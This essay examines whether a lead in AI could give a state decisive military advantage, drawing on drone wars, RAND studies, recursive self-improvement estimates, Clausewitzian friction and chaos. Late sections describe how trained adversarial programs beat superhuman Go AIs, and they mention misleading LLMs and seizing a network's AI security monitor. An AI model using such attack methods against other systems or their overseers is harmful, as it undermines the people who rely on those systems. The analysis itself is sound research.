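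*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, a RAND paper by Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), makes the most ambitious claim for such weapons, that large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. That depends on American factories, which are far from producing such numbers. Scharre reports that Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. An earlier Pentagon program set out to field thousands of autonomous systems and produced hundreds. The Chinese company DJI dominates the market for small commercial drones, and even American-made military drones often contain Chinese parts. China may therefore be better placed than the United States to benefit if numbers prove decisive.

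### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) divides warfare into four contests and tries to work out where AI would change the balance between opponents. The seven RAND researchers, including Frelinger and Mueller of the "Rideout" strategy, call their assessment preliminary, and it rests more on models and history than on data from Ukraine or Iran.

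ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example from researchers who expect AI to favor quantity over quality. In it, 300 superb autonomous fighters face 950 cheaper ones. The better aircraft destroy nine opponents for every one lost, so the square law puts their strength at 9 × 300², or 810,000, against 950², or 902,500, for the cheaper force, which wins narrowly. The ratio of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51. The researchers think it may be about as large as a quality lead gets against a capable opponent.

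Mass used to be expensive because every aircraft needed a trained pilot. A robotic fighter needs neither a pilot nor a cockpit, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. The study estimates that one would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. At that ratio, a force three times as large would cost about two-thirds as much. (A Lanchester battle assumes that all 950 aircraft can reach the fight, which may be harder than building them.)

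In the contest between hiding and finding, the RAND researchers do not expect AI to make the battlefield transparent. Software can combine satellite pictures, radar and intercepted signals faster than people can, but it can also control decoys, generate fake radio traffic and schedule movements for gaps in satellite coverage. They call software that hides forces in these ways a "fog of war machine" and describe it mainly as a way to help them survive. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same name for one of their superweapons.

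Part of the argument is that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This is weaker support than it sounds, because engineers get good approximate answers to many NP-hard problems, and a commander may need only a good guess. The point about decoys is stronger, because a computer cannot recover information that its sensors never collected.

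Drones in Ukraine spot almost anyone who moves in the open, but the armies have responded by spreading out and digging in, which is a kind of hiding. The war therefore contradicts the study less than it first appears to. These tactics let the armies survive but make attacking harder. If AI has the same effect elsewhere, it could make wars longer instead of giving either side a quick victory.

The researchers also doubt that AI will favor either a single all-seeing headquarters or swarms that make every decision for themselves. They expect armed forces to keep mission command, in which senior officers set the objectives and local units decide how to reach them. AI can make both levels more capable, but headquarters and front-line units will each still know things the other doesn't.

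In cyberwar, they think AI may eventually help defenders more than attackers, because it can write software with fewer security holes. But the defensive AI could itself become a target, and an attacker who took over a network's security monitor could gain control of the network.

Hiding, mission command and better code all make it easier to survive an attack, so only the contest over quantity has an obvious way to produce a one-sided result. The researchers think the advantage might go to the side that best reorganizes its forces, which is close to Ding and Dafoe's view of adoption.

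### General models in the targeting room

Some of the AI used in these wars was general-purpose. Large language models are part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that brings intelligence from many sources together on one screen. Scharre writes that the American operations against Iran were likely the first significant use of such models on the battlefield. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces used AI to synthesize intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons that carry out an attack. Planners had to work quickly because commanders often redirected aircraft to new targets in midflight.

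Ukrainian engineers mostly trained small, specialized models on small datasets so that the software would run on cheap chips inside the drone. Israel's reported use of machine learning to recommend targets in Gaza was also closer to specialized AI than to general-purpose AI. A single operation may soon combine both, with a language model helping to choose the target and a narrow model guiding the drone to it.

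American forces averaged more than 330 strikes a day against Iran, but no one can tell from that number how many their planners would have managed with older software. The language model's generality mattered if it saved planners time by moving between reports, maps and schedules without a separate program for each, but not if the model only did a specialized tool's job. Finding out would require giving similar planning teams different tools and comparing their work.

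The war's disappointing end is evidence against the expectation that today's models will turn superior airpower into victory. It does not count against claims about what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence and Amodei calls powerful AI, because the models used in the war fell far short of both.

### What a decisive narrow system would look like

In a hypothetical war, a small country stops an invasion within a week using drones that run only software for flying and recognizing vehicles. The invader has competent troops and otherwise similar equipment, but it fails to find a countermeasure over the next two years and accepts the defender's terms. This would be strong evidence that a specialized system can be decisive, at least in a regional war.

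Each detail rules out another explanation for the invader's defeat. If the invader's troops were careless, as the Iraqis were at 73 Easting, their mistakes might account for it. If the defender simply had more drones, its manufacturing capacity would explain the win. If the invader found a countermeasure within a month, the software's advantage would be temporary. The defender's engineers would also have to show that they could have designed the system without a general model, since otherwise general AI would still have been necessary at the design stage.

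Such clear cases are rare. Scharre cites Biddle's finding that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. Most wars therefore provide no evidence of what a long lead would do, and those that do, such as the 1991 Gulf War, usually involve a much weaker loser.

Ukraine came close to testing whether terminal guidance could give it a decisive advantage, but only a small fraction of its drones had the technology in 2024. By the time it planned to put guidance on half of them, Russia was preparing to mass-produce its own.

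## Whether a lead in AI can grow large enough to be decisive

Russia adopted AI drone guidance little more than a year after Ukraine did, but Aschenbrenner thinks a rival could not catch up in the same way with a country that has superintelligence. Whether he is right depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much AI speeds up military research, and how long each side takes to turn a design into a working force.

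### How many years of technology a lead is worth

If AI speeds up military research tenfold, as Aschenbrenner suggests, a state needs an AI lead of two or three years to gain the 20- to 30-year technological advantage that he thinks won the Gulf War. A four-month lead would give it only about three years. To gain 20 to 30 years from four months, its military research would have to run at 60 to 90 times normal speed.

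| Lead in AI | Technology gained at twice the normal speed | Technology gained at ten times | Speed-up needed for 20 to 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 3.3 years | 60 to 90 times |
| 7 months | 1.2 years | 5.8 years | 34 to 51 times |
| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 20 to 30 times |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 10 to 15 times |

These figures slightly overstate the leader's gain, because its rival keeps inventing at the ordinary pace. After two years at ten times the normal speed, the leader's net gain is 18 years of progress, not 20.

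New designs also have to reach the armed forces. The Cipher Brief argued in June 2026 that an American lead of three to six months is "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces take years to absorb AI. This goes too far. If both countries take five years to build a new weapon and train people to use it, the leader's forces will still be ahead by the same amount, only five years later. What matters is the difference between the two delays. Once both countries have the faster research, the leader's advantage in the field is

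speed-up × (lead in AI + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time).

Suppose research runs ten times as fast, the lead is four months, and each side needs three years to field a weapon. The leader's forces are then 3.3 years ahead, measured at the original pace of research. If the rival needs only two years and eight months, the advantage disappears. If it needs two years, the rival's forces are almost seven years ahead, even though its AI is still behind. A month saved in fielding is worth as much as a month of lead in AI, and each month is worth more progress when research is faster. Ding and Dafoe's argument about adoption therefore has more force when research is fast.

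Equal delays also help the weaker side by giving it years to steal designs or prepare countermeasures before it faces the new weapons. A software weapon could avoid most of this delay.

### How far ahead is the United States?

In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. This gap does not measure the distance between the United States and China, because American companies also release open models and some Chinese models are closed.

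Estimates of the gap between the two countries are in the same range. The Cipher Brief's article puts open Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones and says DeepSeek acknowledged such a gap when it released V4. It also cites Epoch AI's broader estimate of about seven months, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec warned in the same article that China has models outsiders cannot see, so the real gap may be smaller or larger. American companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so the gap could be larger than public tests suggest.

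Despite this uncertainty, the argument for a decisive lead fails at a tenfold speed-up. Even a seven-month lead would be worth less than six years of technological progress at the normal pace. For the argument to hold, the lead would have to be much longer or research much faster.

### How fast is AI speeding up research?

Aschenbrenner's tenfold figure is for military research, and no public measurement of that exists. The evidence from 2026 is about AI research, which is probably easier to speed up. A researcher can run new code immediately and score the result on a benchmark, whereas a new missile has to be tested in flight.

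The most prominent assessment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. According to 董's Chinese summary, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude could complete with only high-level supervision rose from about 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

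That is a remarkable rise, but the share of work AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If researchers do their tasks one after another, and AI reduces the time for 26 percent of the work to zero, the project finishes only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90 percent of the work. The real effect could be larger, because a team can run far more experiments when each one takes less time. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

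Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration. This is consistent with Amodei's claim that progress has been drastically faster since the summer if the speed-up was less than twofold or too recent to count as sustained.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to calculate when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, without more researchers or more computing power. They multiply three quantities:

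1. how much algorithms improve when research effort grows,
2. how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and
3. how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

Each round of improvement produces a faster one if the product is greater than one, but the process gradually stops if it is less than one. They estimate the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second has to be more than about 0.15. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would therefore have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

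The second quantity is the least certain. Anthropic's engineers reported that an early 2026 model made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's leading model in February 2025, and get 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold. They think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

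The conclusion is less certain than the two percentages make it look. According to 董's summary, Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 for the first quantity, from three fields of AI research. Those values lower the threshold to between 8 and 13 percent, so the reported 9 percent might already be enough. Two members of Cunningham's team write in a 2026 note for METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that the calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

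*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above one, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. Passing that threshold would not be obvious at the time. Progress can be rapid while the number is still below one, for instance because companies are buying more chips, and the number can pass one before anybody notices an acceleration.

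Forecasters have become bolder since then. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). That month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the military news site Defense One, that some experts think superintelligence may arrive in 2027. These are predictions about the speed of AI research, not new measurements of it.

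### Would recursion break near-parity?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, because the two countries are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the first country to automate AI research fully could leap ahead to superintelligence. They quote Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and argue that governments cannot assume that the AI companies are wrong when planning for their security.

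According to 董, Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all AI research and the historical returns held, progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half. If the leader's pace rose by the same percentage every month until then, and a rival followed the same path four months later, after 18 months the leader would be progressing at ten times today's pace and the rival at six times. The gap between their systems would then equal about 2.6 years of progress at today's pace, roughly the distance between the best models of early 2024 and those of autumn 2026.

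Hendrycks and Khoja are right that recursion could turn near-parity into a large gap in capability. But the rival would still reach each level four months after the leader. In the weapons calculation, recursion increases the speed-up without lengthening the lead, and a four-month lead still needs a speed-up of 60 to 90 times. If progress later slowed to today's pace, the gap in capability would shrink back to four months of progress at that pace.

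If a recursion takes months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a rival four months behind could start its own before the leader's finishes.

Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest lead in a field such as cyber into a decisive one, according to MK's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. They call such effects uncertain, partly because a new technology may have to wait for new supply chains. That caveat matters much more for missiles than for cyberweapons.

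Researchers disagree about how fast recursive self-improvement would be. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other fields. Growth in the simulation becomes mathematically infinite within six years, which is a long time compared with the current American lead in AI.

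Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. The time each round of the feedback loop takes must shrink rapidly toward zero. If building, training and testing a better model takes three months, a country with a four-month lead completes only one round before its rival reaches the same starting point. If a round took three days, the country might complete dozens, so the length of a round may matter more to a government than the size of each improvement.

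Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI research, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear. The more agents a company assigns to a problem, the more of their work is redundant or wasted. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related limit. If half of a model's compute goes to a process that AI cannot improve, eliminating the other half only doubles efficiency. The result is a "growth spurt," after which efficiency stops improving until AI can improve the remaining process too.

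They also point out that the feedback loop needs only one narrow ability, improving AI. Progress might accelerate in coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while remaining slow in fields where results are harder to judge. This complicates the claim that decisive advantage requires general AI, because a fairly specialized system could start the loop. However, weapons would benefit only if the improvements spread to engineering, testing and planning.

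### What widens a lead, and what closes it

A lead grows only if the rival progresses more slowly than the leader. A rival that moves at half the leader's pace falls another six months behind every year, so a four-month lead takes more than three years to become a two-year lead. Recursive self-improvement could widen the lead faster if the leader passed a threshold that its rival lacked the chips to pass.

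A shortage of computing power is the most plausible reason for a lasting difference in pace. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. Better algorithms may not make up for the shortage, because some of them help mainly in very large training runs. If that pattern continues, a Chinese company that learned an American method might gain much less from it than its inventor did. The American advantage in computing power isn't guaranteed, however. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American datacenter projects in the first three months of 2026.

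Secrecy can also preserve a lead. A company that keeps its best model to itself prevents rivals from distilling it (training their own models on its answers). But the company gives up revenue that could have paid for more chips. A government might cover the loss, though the project would then look more like the kind of bid for dominance that invites sabotage.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that followers can close a gap more easily than advocates of racing assume. Catching up is usually easier than going first, because a follower knows what works, can learn from the leader's products, and can steal from the leader. On a common five-level scale of security, most observers place AI companies at level two or three, and only level five would reliably keep out a determined state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that companies could reach the top levels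 within a few months.

If China stole the weights of the best American model, it would close the gap at once, but perhaps not for long. With a tenth of the chips, it could run only a tenth as many copies, and it would start to fall behind again. A thief therefore has to keep stealing, or steal just before the leader's progress slows. Sabotage delays the leader instead, and the six-month delay that Delaney counts as a success would erase a four-month lead.

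### Is there a level that beats every lower one?

The arithmetic assumes that a larger gap brings a larger advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether the advantage instead comes from crossing a threshold, and they imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to believe that some level N gives whoever has it a decisive strategic advantage over everyone below, including a rival at level N − 1. If so, even a lead of weeks might be decisive.

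They think it more plausible that no single step is decisive. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. They don't restrict the argument to AGI, and allow that another capability, general or specific, might be decisive.

A small improvement can still suddenly change what a system can do. For example, a slight improvement may take a codebreaking program from reading none of an enemy's messages to reading all of them. This is the best reason to take level N seriously. But to dominate a rival with almost equally good AI, the new ability has to defeat every response the rival could make, such as detecting the leak or changing its codes. One breakthrough would probably not be enough. The leader might need several at once, or one that worked before the rival could react.

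They also think an intelligence explosion wouldn't settle the question. It might carry one country many levels ahead, but it would also make that country more likely to lose control of its AI, and therefore its advantage. This risk is a good reason to expect less from winning, but it doesn't show that the lead would be too small if the country kept control.

They summarize the effect on a race with payoffs meant only as a ranking. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone originally gets 4, and its rival gets 0. Because a decisive advantage is uncertain, they reduce the 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking, this is correct, since racing now brings no extra benefit if the rival holds back. But with the same payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their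 case against racing therefore depends on their further argument that restraint makes the rival less likely to race.

### What would settle the matter

Governments and companies could measure most of the quantities in dispute, though few of them have published the results.

| Measurement | Result that would support a decisive lead | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Months by which Chinese developers trail American ones on the same tests, including unreleased models | The lag grows as AI takes over more research | The lag stays at a few months or shrinks |
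| Gain in AI research productivity from each new model | Above the self-sustaining threshold for several models in a row | Below it, or falling as computing power runs short |
| Time needed to build, train and test a better model | It keeps falling toward days | It stays at several months |
| Time from a military requirement to a tested prototype, with and without the latest AI | Much shorter for many kinds of weapon | Much shorter only for software |
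| Time from prototype to trained units in each country | The leader is at least as fast as its rival | The rival is faster by more than its lag in AI |
| Results of exercises between forces whose AI is one, two or five generations apart | One generation is enough to win almost every time | The advantage grows gradually with the distance |

AI companies could supply much of what the second row requires. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The best test of productivity would be an experiment that randomly assigned models of different strength to similar research teams. A cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.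 If doubling the staff alone would achieve little, millions of automated researchers would sit idle much of the time for lack of chips.

Only governments can make the military measurements. The exercises in the last row would be the most direct test of whether a level N exists, but their results would be hard to trust. Planners can pit today's model against last year's, but they cannot test systems that nobody has built. A government that found a decisive level would also have a strong reason to keep it secret.

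## How far superior intelligence can overcome friction, chance and adaptation in war

A long lead in AI could give a state better generals as well as better weapons. Amodei and Zweibelson both imagine huge numbers of AI strategists, but neither asks how often they would lose. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time, because a capable enemy also makes choices. He expects that the first country to use AGI in war will gain real advantages, but smaller ones than most people imagine.

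### A perfect strategist in a guessing game

Weisiger's main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Allies expected the main attack in the Low Countries and sent many of their best troops there, while most of the German tanks came through the Ardennes, a hilly forest farther south. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and sent forces toward the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Weisiger writes that an AGI might have identified the best plan available to Germany, but that plan would still have been a gamble.

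The example supports his point about risk better than his doubts about easy victories. France fell in six weeks to an army with no great overall lead in weapons, so a clever plan, in this case one devised by human officers, can decide a war between near equals when it works. A planner that could read Allied orders would have known whether the deception was succeeding, which would have made the gamble safer.

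A game with invented numbers shows how much depends on such information. An attacker can go north or south, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one route. The attacker wins 20 percent of the time against a guarded route, 90 percent if it goes north and finds the way open, and 70 percent if it goes south and finds the way open. If the defender always guards the north, the attacker goes south and wins 70 percent of the time. But suppose the defender chooses at random and guards the north 58 percent of the time. The attacker's chances are then

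- going north: 0.58 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.9 ≈ 0.49
- going south: 0.58 × 0.7 + 0.42 × 0.2 ≈ 0.49

The defender's random choice, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, makes both routes equally good for the attacker, so superior intelligence doesn't help the attacker choose between them. The defender doesn't need superior intelligence either, because even tossing a fair coin would hold the attacker to 55 percent.

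James Fearon, another political scientist, similarly argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that if a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can anticipate the choice, at least until the order goes out. After that, troops start to move and radios transmit, and an opponent that can detect these signs no longer has to guess where the attack will come.

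| What the attacker has | What the defender does | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| No special advantage | Guards north 58 percent of the time | 49 percent |
| Reports on which route is guarded, right 80 percent of the time | Guards north 58 percent of the time | 67 percent |
| Perfect reports | Guards north 58 percent of the time | 78 percent |
| Perfect reports | Realizes this and always guards north | 70 percent |
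| Weapons that win 60 percent of the time against a guarded route | Guards north 75 percent of the time, its best choice | 68 percent |

Better weapons are not limited in this way. If AI-designed weapons let an attacker break through a guarded route 95 percent of the time, the attacker would win at least that often whatever the defender did. Weisiger's argument therefore identifies a limit on what superior generalship can achieve, but it is a much weaker objection to Aschenbrenner's case, which rests mainly on weapons.

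A side can also lose often and still win a war. If it wins two-thirds of its battles, it wins a best-of-seven series 83 percent of the time, provided the battles are independent and no single defeat is fatal. Superior strategy would therefore be most valuable in a long campaign of many small engagements. It would be least reliable when a government stakes its best forces on one attack, as Germany did in 1940.

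Weisiger would reply that a defender who spreads out, hides, and gives up ground to gain time keeps the attacker's odds of winning low in every battle. He expects an AGI to find the way through such a defense with the fewest losses, but they may still be heavy.

### Friction

Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon, used the word "friction" for everything that makes war harder in practice than on paper. For example, a bridge may be too weak for tanks, a message may arrive an hour late, or an exhausted crew may misread a map. Each problem is small, but an operation needs many things to go right. An operation with 100 independent steps, all of which must succeed, has only about a 37 percent chance of success even if each step has a 99 percent chance.

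AI could help a great deal by making each step more reliable. If each step worked 99.9 percent of the time, the same operation would succeed 90 percent of the time. But commanders might then attempt more complicated operations, and one with 1,000 steps would again succeed only 37 percent of the time. Real operations are less fragile than this, because planners keep reserves and prepare alternatives.

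*Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004) uses the 1991 Gulf War to show that friction persists in modern warfare, and argues that it will not diminish. Aschenbrenner uses the same war to illustrate a decisive lead. Both can be right, because a state can win decisively despite friction, provided it has a large enough margin to absorb its own mistakes or an enemy that suffers more from friction than it does.

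AI may also create new friction. Fearon points out that when a system fails, a commander may not know whether the fault is his own or the work of an enemy inside his network. If both sides worry about this, Fearon thinks it could mildly encourage peace, because it makes any complicated operation riskier to start.

### Why better measurement buys little foresight

Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, argues that Clausewitz understood war as what scientists now call a nonlinear system. In a linear system, doubling a cause doubles its effect, and an analyst can study the parts separately and add up the results. War has neither property. Clausewitz wrote that when tension between two states is high enough, the slightest quarrel can set off an explosion. He also compared war to a wrestling match, in which each wrestler takes positions he could not hold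 without the other pushing back. An analyst with perfect knowledge of one army therefore could not predict how a battle would go.

Some nonlinear systems are also chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome. Suppose that the error in a forecast grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, every day. The forecast then stays useful for

ln(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error) days.

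Measuring the starting position 1,000 times more precisely adds ln 1,000, or about seven, days of foresight. A millionfold improvement adds only about 14 days, because each further week requires another thousandfold improvement.

The best-known example is the weather. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that after about ten days, historical averages for a location give better forecasts than simulations of the atmosphere. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. At that rate, measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would make the ball predictable for only about four more bounces.

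Nobody has measured how quickly forecasting errors grow in a war. Some parts of war are fairly predictable, such as how much fuel a tank division burns. Averages are also easier to forecast than particular events, so an AI might estimate a month's losses well without knowing which units would suffer them. But Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves shift unpredictably, and an enemy that changes its tactics could have the same effect.

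Checking an AI's forecasts would be difficult too. Fearon writes that there can be no real test data for the military events that matter most, only models that rely on many assumptions. A government might not be able to tell whether its AI's predictions were better than its officers' or seriously misleading.

### Reacting faster instead of seeing further

A good objection to the argument from chaos is that an agent can succeed without forecasting very far. The forum post *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that such arguments prove too much, because they would apply equally to humans. People cannot predict the weather a month ahead, but they can build roofs to protect themselves from it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the pinball essay adds that controlling a system usually means avoiding situations that would require genius.

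The same arithmetic shows how valuable quick reactions could be. If errors grow by a factor of e each day, a commander who plans a week ahead and takes no new measurements ends up with about 1,100 times the starting error. Measurements a thousand times more precise would reduce that to about 1.1 times the ordinary commander's starting error. A commander with ordinary measurements who takes new ones every hour never lets the error grow by more than about 4 percent, so in this example frequent checking does as much good as the more precise sensors.

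This makes AI's speed look more useful than its foresight. But the value of speed is weak evidence that decisive advantage requires general AI, because software can be fast without being general. A missile-defense computer already reacts far faster than any officer. Weisiger also thinks many of the benefits of speed would arrive well before AGI. A general system would have an advantage when the situation changed in a way that nobody had programmed a narrow system to handle.

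Forces must also be able to carry out the new decisions. An AI could revise its plan every second, but an armored brigade that takes two days to cross a region cannot change course with each revision. Fast decisions therefore help most with drones, missiles and electronic warfare, and least with moving an army or replacing a sunken ship.

Controlling a chaotic system is even harder when an opponent is trying to control it too. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay replied that opponents much less intelligent than an AI could cancel its influence if they had tighter feedback loops. They could also base some decisions on random numbers that the AI couldn't affect, so it would again have to guess what they would do. Much then depends on the size of the leader's advantage. A superintelligence fighting human military staffs might react many times before they noticed anything, but it probably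 couldn't do that against an AI only a few months behind it.

### How bad players beat superhuman Go programs

Weisiger also expects a military AGI to have blind spots, especially when it is new, because today's AI solves difficult problems but makes elementary mistakes. Experiments that began in 2022 with the board game Go show how an opponent might exploit such a weakness.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned mainly by playing against itself and was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check which moves it would choose in any position, but could not see inside its network. Training them took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

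The best attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it lost to human amateurs. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect that the whole group was about to be captured. Letting KataGo examine ten million positions before each move only reduced the attacker's win rate to 72 percent. The tactic also worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

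KataGo's developer began adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| Defense | Result against earlier attackers | Result against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions that show the attack | The original attacker no longer won any games | A retrained version won up to 92 percent of its games |
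| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender each learned to beat the other | The program lost only a few percent of its games | One attacker won 81 percent, after using less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power |
| A different kind of neural network, a vision transformer | Not designed against a particular attacker | It still lost to attacks that used rings of stones |

The defenses did some good. After the nine rounds, even the strongest attacker won only 42 percent of its games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring of stones, which Tseng and colleagues say people can easily teach a beginner to counter. The program had learned to recognize particular versions but not the general pattern. Another attacker found a new weakness that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

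An attack like the one on Go programs would be harder to develop in war, because an enemy couldn't fight thousands of practice wars against a frozen copy of its opponent's AI. But it might get a copy by stealing one or capturing a drone. A country that bases its military software on an open model, as the PLA has with DeepSeek's, gives every rival something similar to practice on. Practicing on a similar system might be enough, since the Go attack also worked on programs that its inventors had not trained against.

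One can reasonably argue that a more general AI would not have such blind spots. After a strange defeat, a person could read about what had happened and change how they played, and an AGI presumably could too, but KataGo could not. If so, the experiments would strengthen the claim that decisive advantage requires general AI, because specialized systems might be too easy to trick once an enemy had studied them.

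But generality also gives an enemy more to attack. A Go opponent can only place a stone or pass. Someone trying to fool a military AGI could plant false reports, disguise vehicles, tamper with its data or invent a new kind of deception. Tseng and colleagues point out that large language models, which are much more general than KataGo, also fail badly when people design inputs to mislead them. Their evidence, from 2024 or earlier, comes from weaker models than today's. It shows that greater generality had not solved the problem by then, but not that a superintelligence would have the same weaknesses.

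### Enemies adapt

The advantage from a new weapon or an enemy's blind spot lasts only until the enemy adapts. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jammers and nets. Weisiger expects adversaries to adapt to AGI too, since a technology that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's most important target. The side with AGI would have to keep replacing the drones and sensors it lost, so the AGI's usefulness would depend partly on factories.

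Adaptation takes time, however, and a war may end first. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory it disputed with Armenia. France might have learned to counter the German attack with another year. An AI that kept producing new kinds of attack could also stay ahead of an enemy that adapted to each one. Fast adaptation therefore shortens any single advantage but does not rule out a decisive one.

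### When battlefield victory is not enough

Even a state that overcame all these difficulties might not get what it wanted from a war. Like Mateusz, Weisiger points to the American failures in Afghanistan and Iraq, and he adds that a lack of military capacity did not cause them. He thinks AGI might make such problems worse, because people who suspected a message was AI propaganda would resist it more strongly.

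Afghanistan and Iraq were limited wars for the United States, which committed only part of its resources because its survival was not at stake. Such wars often depend on resolve, meaning how much each side will sacrifice for its aims. Suppose a government will spend no more than $400 billion on a war that costs $100 billion a year, and its enemy is prepared to fight for 20 years. The government gives up after four. If AI halves the annual cost, the government can fight for eight years, but it would need to cut the cost by four-fifths to fight for 20.

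AI might weaken public opposition to a war, which often depends on casualties, by replacing soldiers with robots. This would also reduce costs. A superintelligence might even destroy an enemy's forces so quickly that resolve never mattered. This is the best reply to the objection from limited wars, but it works better for some aims than others. A state can sink an invasion fleet without the crews' cooperation, but to govern a hostile population it needs many people to cooperate, or enough surveillance and force to make them obey.

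The objection is therefore stronger against claims of world domination than against claims of decisive military advantage. It also applies to wars between great powers. If nuclear weapons keep either side's survival from being at stake, as Weisiger expects, the remaining disputes will be over interests for which governments will accept only limited losses. These interests can change during a war. Clausewitz thought that a political aim had to adapt to the means used to pursue it, and Beyerchen describes this as feedback. A government that began by defending an island might end up trying to overthrow its enemy, partly because early victories made it more ambitious. A brilliant strategist could win those victories without knowing what its government would want next.

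Lindsay describes war as a "costly bargaining process" even when both sides use AI. He worries that leaders who are overconfident in AI will stumble into long wars that it fails to win.

### Testing whether strategic skill is decisive

The most direct test would be a series of wargames between equal forces, with human commanders playing against an AI and the two sides swapping forces after each game. The series would have to be long, because the win rate from 100 games is accurate only to within about 10 percentage points. The organizers could then shrink the AI's force until it won half its games. If that happened when it had half as many units as its opponent, its skill would be equivalent, under the Lanchester square law, to making each unit four times as effective. That would be an enormous advantage in a war between near equals, but not enough to overcome a much larger enemy.

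The AI would also have to keep winning after its opponents had studied it. In the Go experiments, no one could have predicted from KataGo's record against ordinary players how badly it would do against an attacker trained to beat it. A fair military test would give the human team several months, a copy of the AI and specialized software to search for weaknesses.

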